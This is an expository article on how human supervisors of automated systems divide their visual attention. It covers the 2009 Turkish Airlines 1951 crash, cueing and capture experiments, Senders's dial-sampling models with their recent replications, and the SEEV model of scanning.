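# Top-down and bottom-up attention in monitoring automated systems

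## Supervising automation and the two ways attention is directed

In supervisory control, a machine does a task while a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes when needed. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight, as do many control-room operators and the drivers of partly automated cars. Nobody can look at every instrument at once, so the supervisor has to choose where to look. Psychologists usually distinguish top-down attention, which follows the observer's goals, knowledge and expectations, from bottom-up attention, which follows physical properties of a stimulus, such as motion or sudden onset. An airliner accident in 2009, which investigators could reconstruct almost second by second, involved both.

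### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam Schiphol Airport. Nine people died, including all three pilots, and another 120 were injured. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the trouble began with a faulty height reading.

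Two automated systems were flying the aircraft. The autopilot steered it along a path and the autothrottle controlled engine thrust. Each has several automation modes, settings that determine which targets the system follows and how. In one mode, the autothrottle holds a speed the crew has selected. In another, "retard flare", it pulls the thrust levers back to idle just before the wheels touch the runway. Pilots can check the active modes by reading the mode annunciations, short pieces of text at the top of the primary flight display, the screen in front of each pilot that also shows the aircraft's attitude, airspeed, altitude and heading.

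Retard flare normally starts below 27 feet. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio signal's return from the ground, and the left one was giving a height of −8 feet. The autothrottle, which relies mainly on the left altimeter, never switched to the right one because the left unit marked its reading as valid. The autopilot in use took its height from the right altimeter, which was working. No manual available to the pilots explained this arrangement, so their mental model (the lasting knowledge of a system that lets an operator predict its behaviour) had a gap that they could not have filled in flight.

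Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the glide path, the sloping line down to the runway. The crew selected a steeper descent to reach it, which met the last condition for retard flare. On both primary flight displays the annunciation changed from "MCP SPD", the speed-holding mode, to "RETARD", and the engines went to idle. The pilots would have expected idle thrust at that moment, since they wanted to lose both height and speed. For about 75 seconds the aircraft descended and slowed roughly as they intended. Then its speed fell below the selected 144 knots and kept falling, while the autopilot raised the nose to hold the glide path.

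| Time before the stall warning | Available in the cockpit | What the crew was doing |
|---|---|---|
| About 98 seconds | "RETARD" replaces "MCP SPD" | Starting the descent to the glide path |
| About 40 seconds | Thrust levers stay at idle when thrust should normally rise | Selecting landing flaps |
| 24 seconds | Airspeed falls below 144 knots | Going through the landing checklist |
| 15 seconds | Nose begins to rise beyond its usual angle | Still on the checklist |
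| 9 seconds | Box around the airspeed turns amber and flashes | Finishing the checklist |

The stall warning, a violent shaking of the control columns, came at 460 feet and 107 knots. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward within a second. The captain then took control, the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle, and nine seconds passed before anyone selected full thrust. By then the aircraft had stalled too low to recover.

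The first officer was flying under instruction, so the captain was teaching as well as monitoring, and a third pilot sat behind them to catch what they missed. All three became involved in a checklist that was running late. Two conflicting lights for the speed brakes (panels on the wings) took up nine seconds. When the captain called out 500 feet, he could have read that altitude on the right side of the display. The airspeed, about 125 knots, was at the same eye level on the left side. Nobody recorded the pilots' eye movements, so the Dutch Safety Board inferred their attention from their voices and their actions on the controls. That evidence cannot show whether they never looked at the airspeed or looked at it and failed to take it in.

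Factors other than attention also contributed to the crash. The Board concluded that the crew should have abandoned the landing at 1000 feet, because the approach was not yet stable, and that Boeing could have recognised the altimeter problem as a safety risk years earlier. Duvar English's *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash* relays *New York Times* reporting that the final report still played down Boeing's design choices.

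### Measuring where people look

Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze. To read a word such as "RETARD", a pilot has to look at it or very close to it. Peripheral vision, which covers the rest of the scene, picks up movement and flicker fairly well but gives little detail. People therefore move their eyes in quick jumps, pausing between jumps. Each pause, called a fixation, usually lasts a few tenths of a second.

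Most modern eye trackers record gaze with cameras and infrared light. To quantify the recording, researchers divide the scene into areas of interest, such as the airspeed scale, the altitude scale and the mode annunciations. Dwell time is the share of time that the eyes spend on each area. If a pilot's fixations on the airspeed add up to six seconds in a minute, the dwell time there is 10 percent. Dwell time doesn't show how the looks were spread over the minute, so it misses a difference that matters for monitoring. A pilot who takes twelve half-second looks throughout the minute is much more likely to notice a slow loss of speed than one who takes a single six-second look at the start.

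Attention can move while the eyes stay still. Woodman's *Visual attention* (2026) describes how the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz tested this on himself. He looked into a dark box with his gaze fixed, directed his attention to one region, and lit the box for an instant with a spark. He could make out the objects in that region but could not recognise the others. Posner, Cohen and Rafal, in *Neural Systems Control of Spatial Orienting*, call such shifts covert orienting, and movements of the eyes or body overt orienting. An eye tracker registers only overt orienting, so dwell time is good evidence of what a person had the chance to read but weaker evidence of what the person took in.

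### Cueing and capture

The standard way to measure covert attention is a cueing task that the psychologist Michael Posner and his colleagues developed around 1980. A participant looks at the centre of a screen and presses a key when a target appears to the left or right. In the version that Woodman describes, half of the trials give no hint about the side. In the other half, an arrow points to one side about a second before the target appears, and it is correct 80 percent of the time. People respond faster after a correct arrow than after no hint, and slower after a wrong one. The trials without a hint provide a baseline, so researchers can measure the speedup from attending to the correct side separately from the slowdown from attending to the wrong one.

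In *Attention and the Detection of Signals*, Posner, Snyder and Davidson (1980) interpreted the gain as a shift of a central attentional system towards the expected location. They argued that a rival explanation, that people require less evidence before responding to something in the expected place, ignored important features of the results. The arrow works top-down because it affects only people who understand it and expect it to be right. Researchers can instead use a brief flash at one of the two locations, which works bottom-up and draws attention faster and more reflexively. After roughly 300 milliseconds, the effect of the flash often reverses, and people respond more slowly at the flashed location than elsewhere.

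In one common test of whether an odd colour can pull attention away from a task, people look for a diamond among circles, and on some trials one circle has a different, irrelevant colour. Responses are slower on those trials. The psychologist Jan Theeuwes took this as evidence that the most salient item, the one that stands out most from its surroundings, captures attention whatever the observer intends. Steven Yantis and John Jonides had found that new objects captured attention when they appeared abruptly, but items with a unique colour or brightness did not. Yantis (1993) suggested in *Stimulus-Driven Attentional Capture and Attentional Control Settings* that abrupt onset might be unique in this respect.

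The strongest challenge to both views came from Folk, Remington and Johnston (1992), in *Involuntary covert orienting is contingent on attentional control settings*. They showed participants a cue in the wrong place before the target appeared. An abrupt cue slowed participants who were looking for a target that appeared abruptly, but not those looking for a target of a particular colour. Colour cues had large effects on participants searching for a colour and none on those waiting for an abrupt onset. Capture was involuntary, since nobody wanted to attend to a misleading cue, but it depended on what the person was looking for, so researchers call it contingent capture.

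The experiments imply that how well a warning attracts an operator's attention depends on what the operator is looking for. A pilot watching for a speed problem may notice an amber flash more readily than one waiting for a green light to confirm a checklist item. This is an extrapolation from delays of a fraction of a second on sparse displays, whereas the crew of flight 1951 missed a falling airspeed for 24 seconds.

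### Does selection history need a category of its own?

In 2012 Edward Awh, Artem Belopolsky and Theeuwes called the division into top-down and bottom-up a failed dichotomy. They objected that some strong biases in attention come from neither current goals nor physical salience. They grouped these under selection history, the lasting effect of past looking and reward.

Reward provides the clearest example. Brian Anderson and colleagues trained people to associate a target colour with high reward. When the same people later searched for a shape, colour no longer mattered, but a distractor in the formerly rewarded colour still slowed them down. Their goal cannot explain this, because attending to the distractor worked against the task. Salience cannot explain it either if an equally conspicuous item without the reward history draws less attention. Priming is a simpler case, in which people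 find a red target faster if recent targets were also red. Failing and Theeuwes (2017), in *Selection history*, add statistical learning, in which people pick up regularities in where or how things appear, often without knowing it.

Critics accepted most of these findings but disputed the classification. Eimer and Kiss (2010) had already pointed out that priming exists only because observers used top-down control to select targets on earlier trials. A 2013 review, *What is Bottom-Up and What is Top-Down in Predictive Coding?*, recasts the distinction in terms of the brain's predictions about incoming information. One section questions whether a third category defined so broadly would help. *"Top-down" Does Not Mean "Voluntary"* (Gaspelin and Luck, 2018) gives the most direct answer. Psychologists have long used "top-down" for any influence of context, learning or expectation on perception,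 including involuntary ones. For example, a practised reader sees an ambiguous letter as an H in one word and an A in another without deciding to. In this usage, selection history is a form of top-down control, and the mistake is to equate "top-down" with "deliberate".

Gaspelin and Luck are right about the term "top-down", and fixing its meaning settles part of the dispute. But anyone who wants to change where people look still needs to know whether a goal or a habit is directing their attention, because an instruction can change a goal within seconds, while a habit built by reward can survive the instruction. There is also some evidence that learned biases differ from salience. McKinney, Stilwell and Anderson (2025) report in *Selection history upweights and downweights attentional priority without modulating perceived salience* that experience can raise or lower an item's priority for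 attention without changing how much it appears to stand out. Sisk, Remington and Jiang (2018) argue in *The Risks of Downplaying Top-Down Control* that goals often dominate when several influences compete.

### The capture debate in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work concerns a proposed compromise, the signal suppression hypothesis. It holds that a salient item automatically generates a signal to attend to it, but that people can suppress this signal before their attention moves. Suppression should work when people search for a specific feature ("find the circle") and fail when they search for whatever looks different, because a salient distractor also matches that search.

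Nearly all the support for suppression came from items with an odd colour, which left open whether stronger stimuli could overcome it. In *Avoidance of capture by motion onset*, Nair, Ma and Abrams (2026) tested objects that suddenly start to move. An irrelevant moving object slowed people in a search where the experimenters expected no suppression, but had no effect when participants searched for a shape specified in advance. So the start of motion, which designers might hope would always attract attention, did not reliably do so.

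*Within-trial and across-trial distractor rejection mechanisms* also cites several findings that a salient distractor interferes less when it occurs often or appears in a familiar colour or location. Alerts that operators see many times a day may likewise attract less attention, although these experiments used neither alerts nor working operators.

This research has not produced a consensus. Drisdelle, Zivony and Eimer (2025), in *Unpredictable singleton distractors in visual search can be subject to second-order suppression*, say that when people can resist capture is a matter of "vigorous debate". *Re-examining electrophysiological evidence for proactive suppression of salient visual distractors* revisits the brain recordings behind the suppression account. In October 2026, Woodman still presented the contest between goals and salience as open, though he reported agreement that at least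 these two kinds of factor determine what people select.

### Why studies of monitoring keep the split

That minimal agreement is enough for most work on supervisory control. The two kinds of influence call for different remedies. Training, procedures and better knowledge of the system change what an operator expects and looks for, while a designer can change the size, colour, movement or timing of a signal. Models of monitoring such as SEEV, which combines salience with effort, expectancy and value, also treat the two influences separately.

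Individual differences also provide some support for the division between top-down and bottom-up attention. In *Bottom-up and top-down attention are independent*, Pinto, van der Leij and colleagues gave a large representative sample of the Dutch population one task that measured search efficiency and another that measured capture by an odd item, and concluded that the two kinds of attention are independent. This suggests that the division reflects a real difference, though it does not rule out a third influence.

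The effects of selection history are harder to identify outside the laboratory. Experimenters can control which colour earned a reward an hour ago, but not what a pilot has looked at over thousands of flights. Years of seeing annunciations change without consequence could leave a pilot with a habit of not looking at them, a reasonable expectation that they will not matter, or both, and gaze records will often fit either explanation.

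On flight 1951, the thrust levers are the clearest example of why it is useful to distinguish top-down from bottom-up attention. After about a minute, the levers should have moved forward but did not. A still lever has no motion or onset to draw the eye, so only a pilot who expected it to move, and checked, would have noticed.

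## How often to look: sampling by expected rate of change

A supervisor needs to check an instrument more often when its reading can change quickly. John Senders, a researcher in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), expressed this idea mathematically in the 1950s and 1960s, and many later models of monitoring build on his work.

Senders was reacting to a study by Paul Fitts and colleagues, who around 1950 had recorded where 40 pilots looked during landings. They took the number of looks per second as a sign of an instrument's importance and the length of each look as a sign of how hard it was to read. Senders found this too descriptive because it didn't predict how often a pilot ought to look. Neville Moray, another researcher on monitoring, later objected that the pilots may have looked most at the instruments whose pointers moved fastest, whatever their importance.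 Nobody could check this because Fitts's group had not recorded the readings.

### The dial-watching task

Senders's participants sat in front of four or six dials and pressed a switch whenever a pointer went past a limit on either side. Each pointer followed a sum of dozens of sine waves with random starting points. The movement looked unpredictable, but the experimenter knew its statistical properties exactly. The most important was bandwidth, the highest frequency in the signal, measured in hertz (cycles per second). A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.03 Hz drifts, because its fastest component takes 33 seconds to complete a cycle. At 0.48 Hz, the fastest component takes about two seconds.

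In the original experiment, five students watched four dials for an hour a day on 30 days. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) describes in detail a later series for NASA, which used six dials and five high-school students. The dials were about 12 degrees of visual angle apart, which Senders thought was far enough to stop people reading them from the corner of the eye. A camera filmed each participant's eyes at 12 frames a second, and the researchers went through the film to find which dial the person was looking at. The students believed that their bonuses depended on accuracy, but the experimenters awarded them at random.

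### Periodic sampling

Senders took his central idea from the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem in communications engineering. To reconstruct a signal from separate readings, one must take them at a rate of at least twice the signal's bandwidth. *On Senders's Models of Visual Sampling Behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) illustrates this with a signal made of two waves, at 0.03 and 0.48 Hz. Readings taken 0.3, 0.5 or 0.75 times a second produce a wrong curve. One reading a second recovers the signal perfectly, because it exceeds 0.96 Hz, twice the higher frequency.

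Senders treated the eye as the device that takes the readings. An ideal observer should then look at a dial of bandwidth W at least 2W times a second. If each look lasts D seconds, the dial takes up a share of the observer's time equal to

T = 2WD.

The total demand is the sum of T for all the dials. One person can cope if the total is 1 or less, and a designer can use it to decide whether a panel has room for another instrument.

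The table shows this calculation for the six dials in the NASA series, with each look lasting 0.3 seconds. The last two columns are for Senders's random model, which comes next.

| Bandwidth W (Hz) | Share of time needed, 2WD | Seconds between looks if periodic | Share of looks if random | Mean seconds between looks if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.8% | 16.7 | 2.5% | 12 |
| 0.05 | 3.0% | 10.0 | 4.2% | 7.2 |
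| 0.12 | 7.2% | 4.2 | 10.0% | 3.0 |
| 0.20 | 12.0% | 2.5 | 16.7% | 1.8 |
| 0.32 | 19.2% | 1.6 | 26.7% | 1.1 |
| 0.48 | 28.8% | 1.0 | 40.0% | 0.75 |
| All six | 72% | | 100% | |

The total demand is 0.72, so one person can watch all six dials and have 28 percent of the time left over. This result depends on how long each look takes. Senders assumed 0.4 seconds, including the time the eyes need to move between dials, which raises the demand to 0.96. He chose these bandwidths to keep his participants almost fully occupied.

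He also expected people to look longer when they had to read a dial more precisely, since a finer reading takes in more information. To test this, researchers in the NASA series covered most of the scale marks on two dials, expecting people to need longer looks to judge the pointer's position. The looks did not get longer. The participants had by then been reading dials almost daily for about two months, and the researchers suspected that they had lost interest.

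A more basic difficulty is that people in these experiments only had to notice when a pointer passed a limit, not reconstruct a signal. Senders and colleagues acknowledged that in such a task, how often people look should follow bandwidth only if all the pointers swing equally widely and have equally distant limits. A fast pointer that never comes near its limit, for example, needs little watching.

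### Random sampling weighted by bandwidth

Senders did not believe that people look at dials on a fixed timetable. With several dials the timetables would soon clash, since two dials would fall due at the same moment. His random constrained model drops the timetable and keeps the proportions. Each time the eyes move, they choose a dial by a weighted lottery in which the chance of choosing dial i is its share of the total bandwidth:

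pᵢ = Wᵢ / ΣW.

The six bandwidths add up to 1.20 Hz, so the fastest dial gets 0.48/1.20, or 40 percent, of the looks, and the slowest gets 2.5 percent. The mean time from one look at a dial to the next is D/p, or 0.75 seconds for the fastest dial and 12 seconds for the slowest. These intervals are shorter than the periodic ones because the observer in this model never rests. At 0.3 seconds per look, the observer makes 3.3 looks a second, while periodic sampling of these dials needs only 2.4.

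Random looking can leave a dial unchecked for much longer than its average interval. The chance that dial i first comes up on the k-th look is (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹p, a distribution with a long tail. The slowest dial has a mean interval of 12 seconds between looks, but the chance of it going more than 30 seconds without one is about 8 percent.

The lottery also affects what an eye-movement record can show. It will sometimes choose the same dial twice in a row, and on film two consecutive looks at one dial are indistinguishable from a single longer one. Glances at the fastest dial should therefore appear fewer and longer, averaging 0.5 seconds instead of 0.3. This lowers the slope of the line relating glances per second to bandwidth, which is the usual summary of the data. Someone who looked at each dial exactly 2W times a second, in random order, would produce a slope of about 1.2 on these six dials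 instead of 2.

### Conditional sampling

Neither model accounts for what the observer saw on the last look. Senders explained why this matters by describing a person trying to read beside a swimming pool while a baby crawls on the grass. The reader will look up again soon if the baby was near the edge or heading for it at the last glance, but can finish the page if it was far away. A lively baby also needs more glances than a sluggish one, and bandwidth captures only this difference.

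In the conditional model, the observer is certain of the pointer's position at the moment of looking and grows less certain afterwards. How fast the certainty fades depends on the signal's autocorrelation, ρ(τ), the correlation between the signal now and the same signal τ seconds later. For signals of the kind that Eisma and colleagues simulated,

ρ(τ) = sin(2πWτ) / (2πWτ).

The autocorrelation ρ(τ) starts at 1 and falls towards 0, and it falls faster when the bandwidth is higher. If the last reading was Y, the best guess τ seconds later is ρ(τ)Y, with an uncertainty of σ√(1 − ρ(τ)²), where σ is the long-run standard deviation of the pointer's position.

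Suppose the 0.48 Hz pointer has a standard deviation of 100 degrees and a limit at 100 degrees, and the observer has just read 70. A tenth of a second later, the best guess is 68.9 degrees, give or take 17.3, and the chance that the pointer is past the limit is 3.6 percent. That chance rises to about 24 percent at 0.47 seconds, then falls towards its long-run level of 16 percent. After a full second, the best guess has fallen to 2.9 degrees and the reading is almost useless.

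Senders considered more than one rule for using this curve. The observer might look again when the chance of a crossing peaks, or as soon as it passes a tolerable level. With a tolerance of 10 percent, an observer who read 70 degrees should look back after 0.15 seconds. That is shorter than a typical fixation, so in practice the observer should keep looking at the dial. After a reading of 0 degrees, the wait is 0.53 seconds. The slowest dial has one sixteenth of the bandwidth, so both waits are 16 times as long, at 2.3 and 8.5 seconds.

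The observer in Senders's conditional model remembers what the dial showed at the last look, knows how quickly it generally changes, and gets no more information about it until the next look. This is therefore a model of top-down attention, as are the periodic and random models, in which the observer knows only the bandwidths.

### What Senders's participants did

With four dials (0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 Hz), the rate of looking closely matched the sampling theorem. It rose almost linearly with bandwidth, with a slope of 2.44 against the theoretical minimum of 2. With six dials, the relationship was just as linear, but the slope was only 0.61.

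Part of the shortfall comes from how looks were counted. When Senders and colleagues corrected one six-dial experiment for repeated looks at the same dial, the slope rose from about 0.6 to 1.34. The participants still looked too rarely at the fastest dial, 0.82 times a second instead of 0.96, and too often at the slowest, 0.22 times instead of 0.06. Eisma and colleagues attribute the shallow slope to the heavier demands of six dials. But the bandwidths add up to 1.20 Hz on both the four-dial and six-dial panels, so Senders's formula gives them the same total demand. Any extra difficulty in watching six dials must come from something the formula leaves out.

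Senders thought forgetting was one reason people look at slow dials more often than the periodic model predicts. Under that model, the observer can leave the slowest dial for more than 16 seconds, and by then may no longer remember where the pointer was. The observer's uncertainty grows as memory fades as well as when the pointer moves, so extra looks are a sensible response. People may also read a pointer's speed as well as its position. An extension of the sampling theorem shows that this halves the number of readings they need, from 2W to W per second.

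The signals may also have been too easy to monitor. Some pointers seemed to swing like pendulums, so the researchers ran the task again with electronically generated noise. Participants said the new signals were much harder. The two participants whose films the researchers had analysed looked away from the dials about 0.5 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent in the other experiments. Their slope was also closer to 2.

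An equipment fault provided some of the best evidence that expectation directs the eyes. During one participant's recording, the 0.48 Hz dial stopped working. Other participants looked at that dial about 30 times a minute when it worked. She looked at the stopped dial 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and 9 in the third, and by the tenth minute she had stopped looking at it. A motionless pointer could not have drawn her eyes, so something she had learned in about ten hours of practice must have sent them there. She may have believed the dial would move again, or she may simply have had a habit of looking in that direction. Selection history makes these two explanations hard to separate. Either way, the effect faded within minutes once looking showed her nothing new, which is also relevant to monitoring automation that rarely fails.

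Even with practice, most participants did not notice when two signals were related. In another experiment, the researchers built one dial's signal largely out of another's, so that the two correlated at 0.9. Anyone who knew this could have inferred much of one reading from the other. Only one of the five participants noticed, and together the two dials received only about 7 percent less viewing time than the researchers would have expected for two independent dials.

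### When a look has a cost

The sampling theorem gives the rate that preserves all the information in a signal. A supervisor may not need all of it, and looking takes time and effort. In *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, Sheridan (1970) therefore asked how long a supervisor should wait between looks to get the highest payoff, assuming the supervisor resets the controls after each look using the best information available.

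Sheridan's method, Bayesian preposterior analysis, estimates the value of a look beforehand. For each possible reading, the supervisor works out how much adjusting the controls in response would improve on leaving them as they are. The average of these improvements, weighted by the probability of each reading, is the expected gain from looking. A look is worth taking when this gain exceeds what the supervisor gives up to look.

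A simpler calculation than Sheridan's shows how the trade-off behaves. Suppose each look costs c, and the loss from outdated control settings grows with the square of the error. For short waits, that loss rises roughly with the square of both the bandwidth and the waiting time, so the total cost per second is about

c/τ + kW²τ²,

where τ is the wait between looks and k is a constant. The total is lowest when τ is proportional to the cube root of c/W². A look that costs eight times as much should make the supervisor wait only twice as long. A signal with eight times the bandwidth calls for four times as many looks, not eight. Looking less than in proportion to bandwidth can therefore be good policy when looks are expensive.

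An operator who looks at one of several instruments risks missing something on the others. The engineer J. R. Carbonell built this risk into a queueing model in 1966. In the model, the operator looks next at the instrument where waiting any longer carries the greatest risk, which depends on both the probability that its reading will go out of limits and the damage that would do.

People sometimes look again sooner than they should. Sheridan and Rouse had participants predict a randomly fluctuating signal, and the participants tended to avoid long prediction intervals even when these were optimal. Senders's participants made a similar error by returning too often to the slowest dials.

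### The 2018 replication

Senders's findings came from groups of about five people, and for decades hardly anyone repeated his experiments. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, ran the six-dial task with 86 university students and an eye tracker that took 2,000 measurements a second. The students watched seven 90-second videos of dials with Senders's bandwidths and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a marked line.

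Glances per second rose with bandwidth at a slope of 0.64, very close to Senders's 0.61. Unlike Senders, the researchers knew where every pointer was at every moment, so they could relate each look to the dial's state. Students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the line as when it was 45 degrees away. Fast movement also attracted looks, whether the pointer was approaching the line or leaving it. Low-bandwidth pointers rarely moved quickly, but when they did, they drew about as many looks as high-bandwidth ones.

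The slope also depended on how the dials were arranged. It was 1.00 when the two fastest dials were in the middle of the panel and 0.44 in the arrangement that required the most eye movement. Senders had not reported how his dials were arranged, so layout could account for some of the differences between his experiments.

Eisma and colleagues concluded that people are conditional samplers, but their evidence differs from what Senders's conditional model predicts. In his model, people decide when to return to a dial based on what it showed at their last look, whereas the 2018 analysis relates looking to what the dial is showing at that moment. A student looking elsewhere could only have known that a pointer had just sped up by seeing it peripherally, so this part of the result points to bottom-up attention. The effect of distance from the line is harder to interpret, because students may have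 kept looking at a dial when they saw that a crossing was close.

Senders had insisted that his theory applied only to experienced observers, since they must learn the bandwidths before they can look in proportion to them. The 2018 students practised for 20 seconds with a single dial, yet they distinguished fast dials from slow ones within the first 15 seconds of a video. Their slope rose only from 0.61 in the first video to 0.68 in the last.

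### Hiding the periphery

A high-bandwidth pointer also moves faster. In the 2018 videos, the average speed was 6 degrees a second for the slowest dial and 44 for the fastest. A person who has learned which dials change fastest will therefore look at them in much the same pattern as a person whose eyes go to whatever is moving. To tell the two apart, researchers have to remove the visible movement and see whether the pattern remains.

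In *Expectancy or Salience?*, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) used a gaze-contingent window, a display that changes according to where the person is looking. The 33 participants, all students, saw the dial they were looking at through a circular opening slightly larger than the dial. The opening followed their eyes with a delay of about 20 milliseconds, and everything outside it was plain grey. The dials were far enough apart that nobody could see two properly by looking between them. Each participant watched seven 60-second videos with the window and the same seven in full view. Nineteen began with full view and 14 with the window.

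| Measure | Full view | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of glances per second against bandwidth | 0.47 | 0.095 |
| Slope of dwell time against bandwidth (percentage points per Hz) | 33.6 | 13.9 |
| Line crossings detected | 46.8% | 31.1% |
| False presses per second | 0.117 | 0.059 |

In full view, the students behaved much as in 2018. With the window, they glanced at fast and slow dials almost equally often. The effect held for nearly everyone, and the highest individual glance-rate slope with the window, 0.34, was still below the full-view average. In full view, people were also more likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was moving fast, but with the window, pointer speed made almost no difference.

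Hiding the other dials cut the slope of glance rate against bandwidth by 80 percent. It should have had little effect if the students were choosing dials by what they knew about bandwidth, because that knowledge does not depend on seeing the dials. Much of what looks like expectation when all the dials were visible must therefore have come from movement the students saw in peripheral vision. Senders's line relating glance rate to bandwidth can appear even when people know very little about the bandwidths, as long as they can see the pointers move.

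Dwell time fell by about 59 percent, less steeply than the glance rate. So people using the window still spent more time on the fast dials, mainly because they stayed longer on each look. They also still tended to look at pointers when they were near the line. Eisma and colleagues suggest that people waited for a pointer to cross if they found it close to the line, and moved on if it was far away. This resembles Senders's conditional sampling, except that the reading affected how long people stayed more than when they came back.

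The window hid the other dials' positions as well as their motion, however, so participants had to aim their eyes from memory, and they made fewer and longer glances. This general slowing may explain some of the fall in the slope. But slowing alone would not explain why pointer speed stopped having an effect, which is more direct evidence that motion had guided their eyes.

The detection scores should be read with more caution than the eye movements. A press counted as a detection if it came within half a second before or after a crossing. With 52 to 78 crossings a minute, even a random press would often have counted. Participants pressed more often in full view (0.59 times a second) than with the window (0.37), which would have raised their full-view score somewhat regardless of what they saw. But the share of presses that were false was similar, about 20 percent in full view and 16 percent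 with the window, so more frequent pressing probably doesn't fully explain the full-view advantage.

### Minutes of practice and hours of practice

In under a minute, participants learned something about which dials needed watching. From the first 15 seconds of a video to the last 15, the dwell-time slope rose from 28.4 to 35.7 points per hertz in full view and from 10.0 to 16.3 with the window. The gain with the window is the clearer sign of expectation, because peripheral motion could not have contributed to it. Detections across the seven window videos also rose, from 29 to 34 percent.

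The dials changed places from one video to the next, so participants had to start learning again every minute. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge that this made it hard to form expectations, and that with enough exposure people might rely less on peripheral vision. Senders gave his participants up to 30 hours of exposure. An experiment could settle the question by training people for hours over several days with the dials in one arrangement, then blocking their peripheral vision.

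Senders's observations suggest that practice changes detection more than it changes the pattern of looking. He reported that detection kept improving for about 20 hours. The pattern of looking settled after two or three hours according to the 1966 report, although he later put the figure at about ten. Even in the first hour, his participants' looking rates differed only in minor ways from their final ones. This would be expected if motion guided their eyes from the start, and the slow improvement in detection suggests that long practice improves something other than the choice of dial.

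His precautions against peripheral vision were probably inadequate, too. He had spaced the dials and thinned the pointers to keep people from reading them without looking directly at them. But in a 1955 study, he and two colleagues had found that people could distinguish pointer positions 45 degrees apart almost perfectly, even when the dial was as much as 40 degrees from their line of sight. The dials in his monitoring task were only about 12 degrees apart, and noticing that a pointer is moving is easier than reading its position.

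Expectation could still play a larger role in trained observers. People looked at the dead dial after ten hours of practice, which shows that training can direct the eyes to a place where nothing is moving. Trained and untrained people had similar slopes, but they may have reached them in different ways, since a trained person could choose from knowledge the same dials that attract a beginner's eyes by moving. The 2023 result is most likely to hold for people who are new to a display or who work with one whose layout keeps changing.

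The cause may not matter for calculating workload as long as the signals move visibly and stay in view. But supervisors also have to check things whose changes they can't notice in peripheral vision, such as a figure on another page of a display or a line of text that changes once an hour. The window condition is closer to that kind of work, and there the rate of looking hardly followed bandwidth. A model that uses bandwidth to represent what the operator expects, as SEEV does, could therefore predict well on a panel of moving pointers but overestimate how well a newcomer will distribute looks among sources that are out of sight.

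## Goals, expectations, effort and salience in one model: SEEV

The dials in Senders's experiments didn't represent anything real, so they were all equally important. In most real work, some instruments matter more than others, since running out of fuel is worse for a driver than misreading the speed. Some also take more effort to look at. Carbonell's and Sheridan's models accounted for some of these differences, and a model that Kvalseth and colleagues published in 1977 combined a penalty for looking with a penalty for error. Around 2001, the psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues combined these factors in SEEV, a model named after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. It predicts how an operator will divide looking time among several areas of interest.

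### The four terms

Salience is how strongly something stands out, so a flashing warning is highly salient. Effort is the work needed to look at a source. Reading an overhead panel takes more effort than reading an instrument straight ahead because the pilot has to turn their head. Expectancy is how likely the operator thinks a source is to show something new, and analysts usually estimate it from the source's bandwidth or how often events occur there. Value is how much the information matters to the operator's tasks, including the consequences of missing it.

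Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, combine the terms by addition:

P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(AOI) is the probability of looking at an area of interest. The capital letters stand for properties of the display and the task, and the lower-case letters for how strongly each property guides the eyes. Effort has a minus sign because it discourages looking. An analyst divides each area's score by the total for all areas to get its share of looking time.

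Byrne and Kirlik (2004), in *Integrated Modeling of Cognition and the Information Environment*, describe expectancy and value as top-down and salience and effort as bottom-up. Effort is only loosely bottom-up, because an awkward position discourages looking but doesn't draw the eyes anywhere. Eisma and colleagues found that fast signals also attract looks through peripheral vision, so expectancy is not purely top-down when an analyst measures it by bandwidth.

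An ideal monitor would follow expectancy and value alone, looking at each instrument according to the chance of finding something new and how much it would matter. It would not give extra looks to a conspicuous light that has no bearing on the task, or neglect an important gauge because it is dim or off to one side. Analysts therefore often set salience and effort to zero and use the remaining "EV" model as a standard for good scanning. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) calls this the prescriptive version of SEEV and the full formula the descriptive one. However, looks that take more effort should be rarer, as in Sheridan's analysis, so it can be sensible to check a distant instrument less often. Leaving effort out is therefore safest when all the instruments are about equally easy to check.

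### Adding or multiplying

Another version of the model multiplies expectancy by value:

P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + (ex·EX × v·V)

The additive and multiplicative versions differ most for an important display that hardly ever changes. The additive version predicts a fair number of looks because the display is important, while the multiplicative version predicts very few because a look will probably reveal nothing new. Multiplication is closer to expected value in economics, where the value of an outcome is weighted by its probability. Researchers have not settled on one form. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022), which sets out tests for small drones and their control screens, uses a sum for one measure of attention and a product for another.

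Byrne and Kirlik compared the two in a task modelled on Senders's four dials. Fifteen students watched four gauges for an hour a day over five days and pressed a key whenever a pointer entered an alarm zone. The gauges had the same bandwidths as Senders's and were worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 points per alarm. The researchers then predicted each gauge's dwell time from its bandwidth and value, once early in practice and once late, for each of three groups. The sum fitted better in all six comparisons, even after adjusting for its extra coefficient. The results suggest that a valuable gauge attracts some looking even when it moves slowly, but each group had only five people and half the planned participants had not yet been tested.

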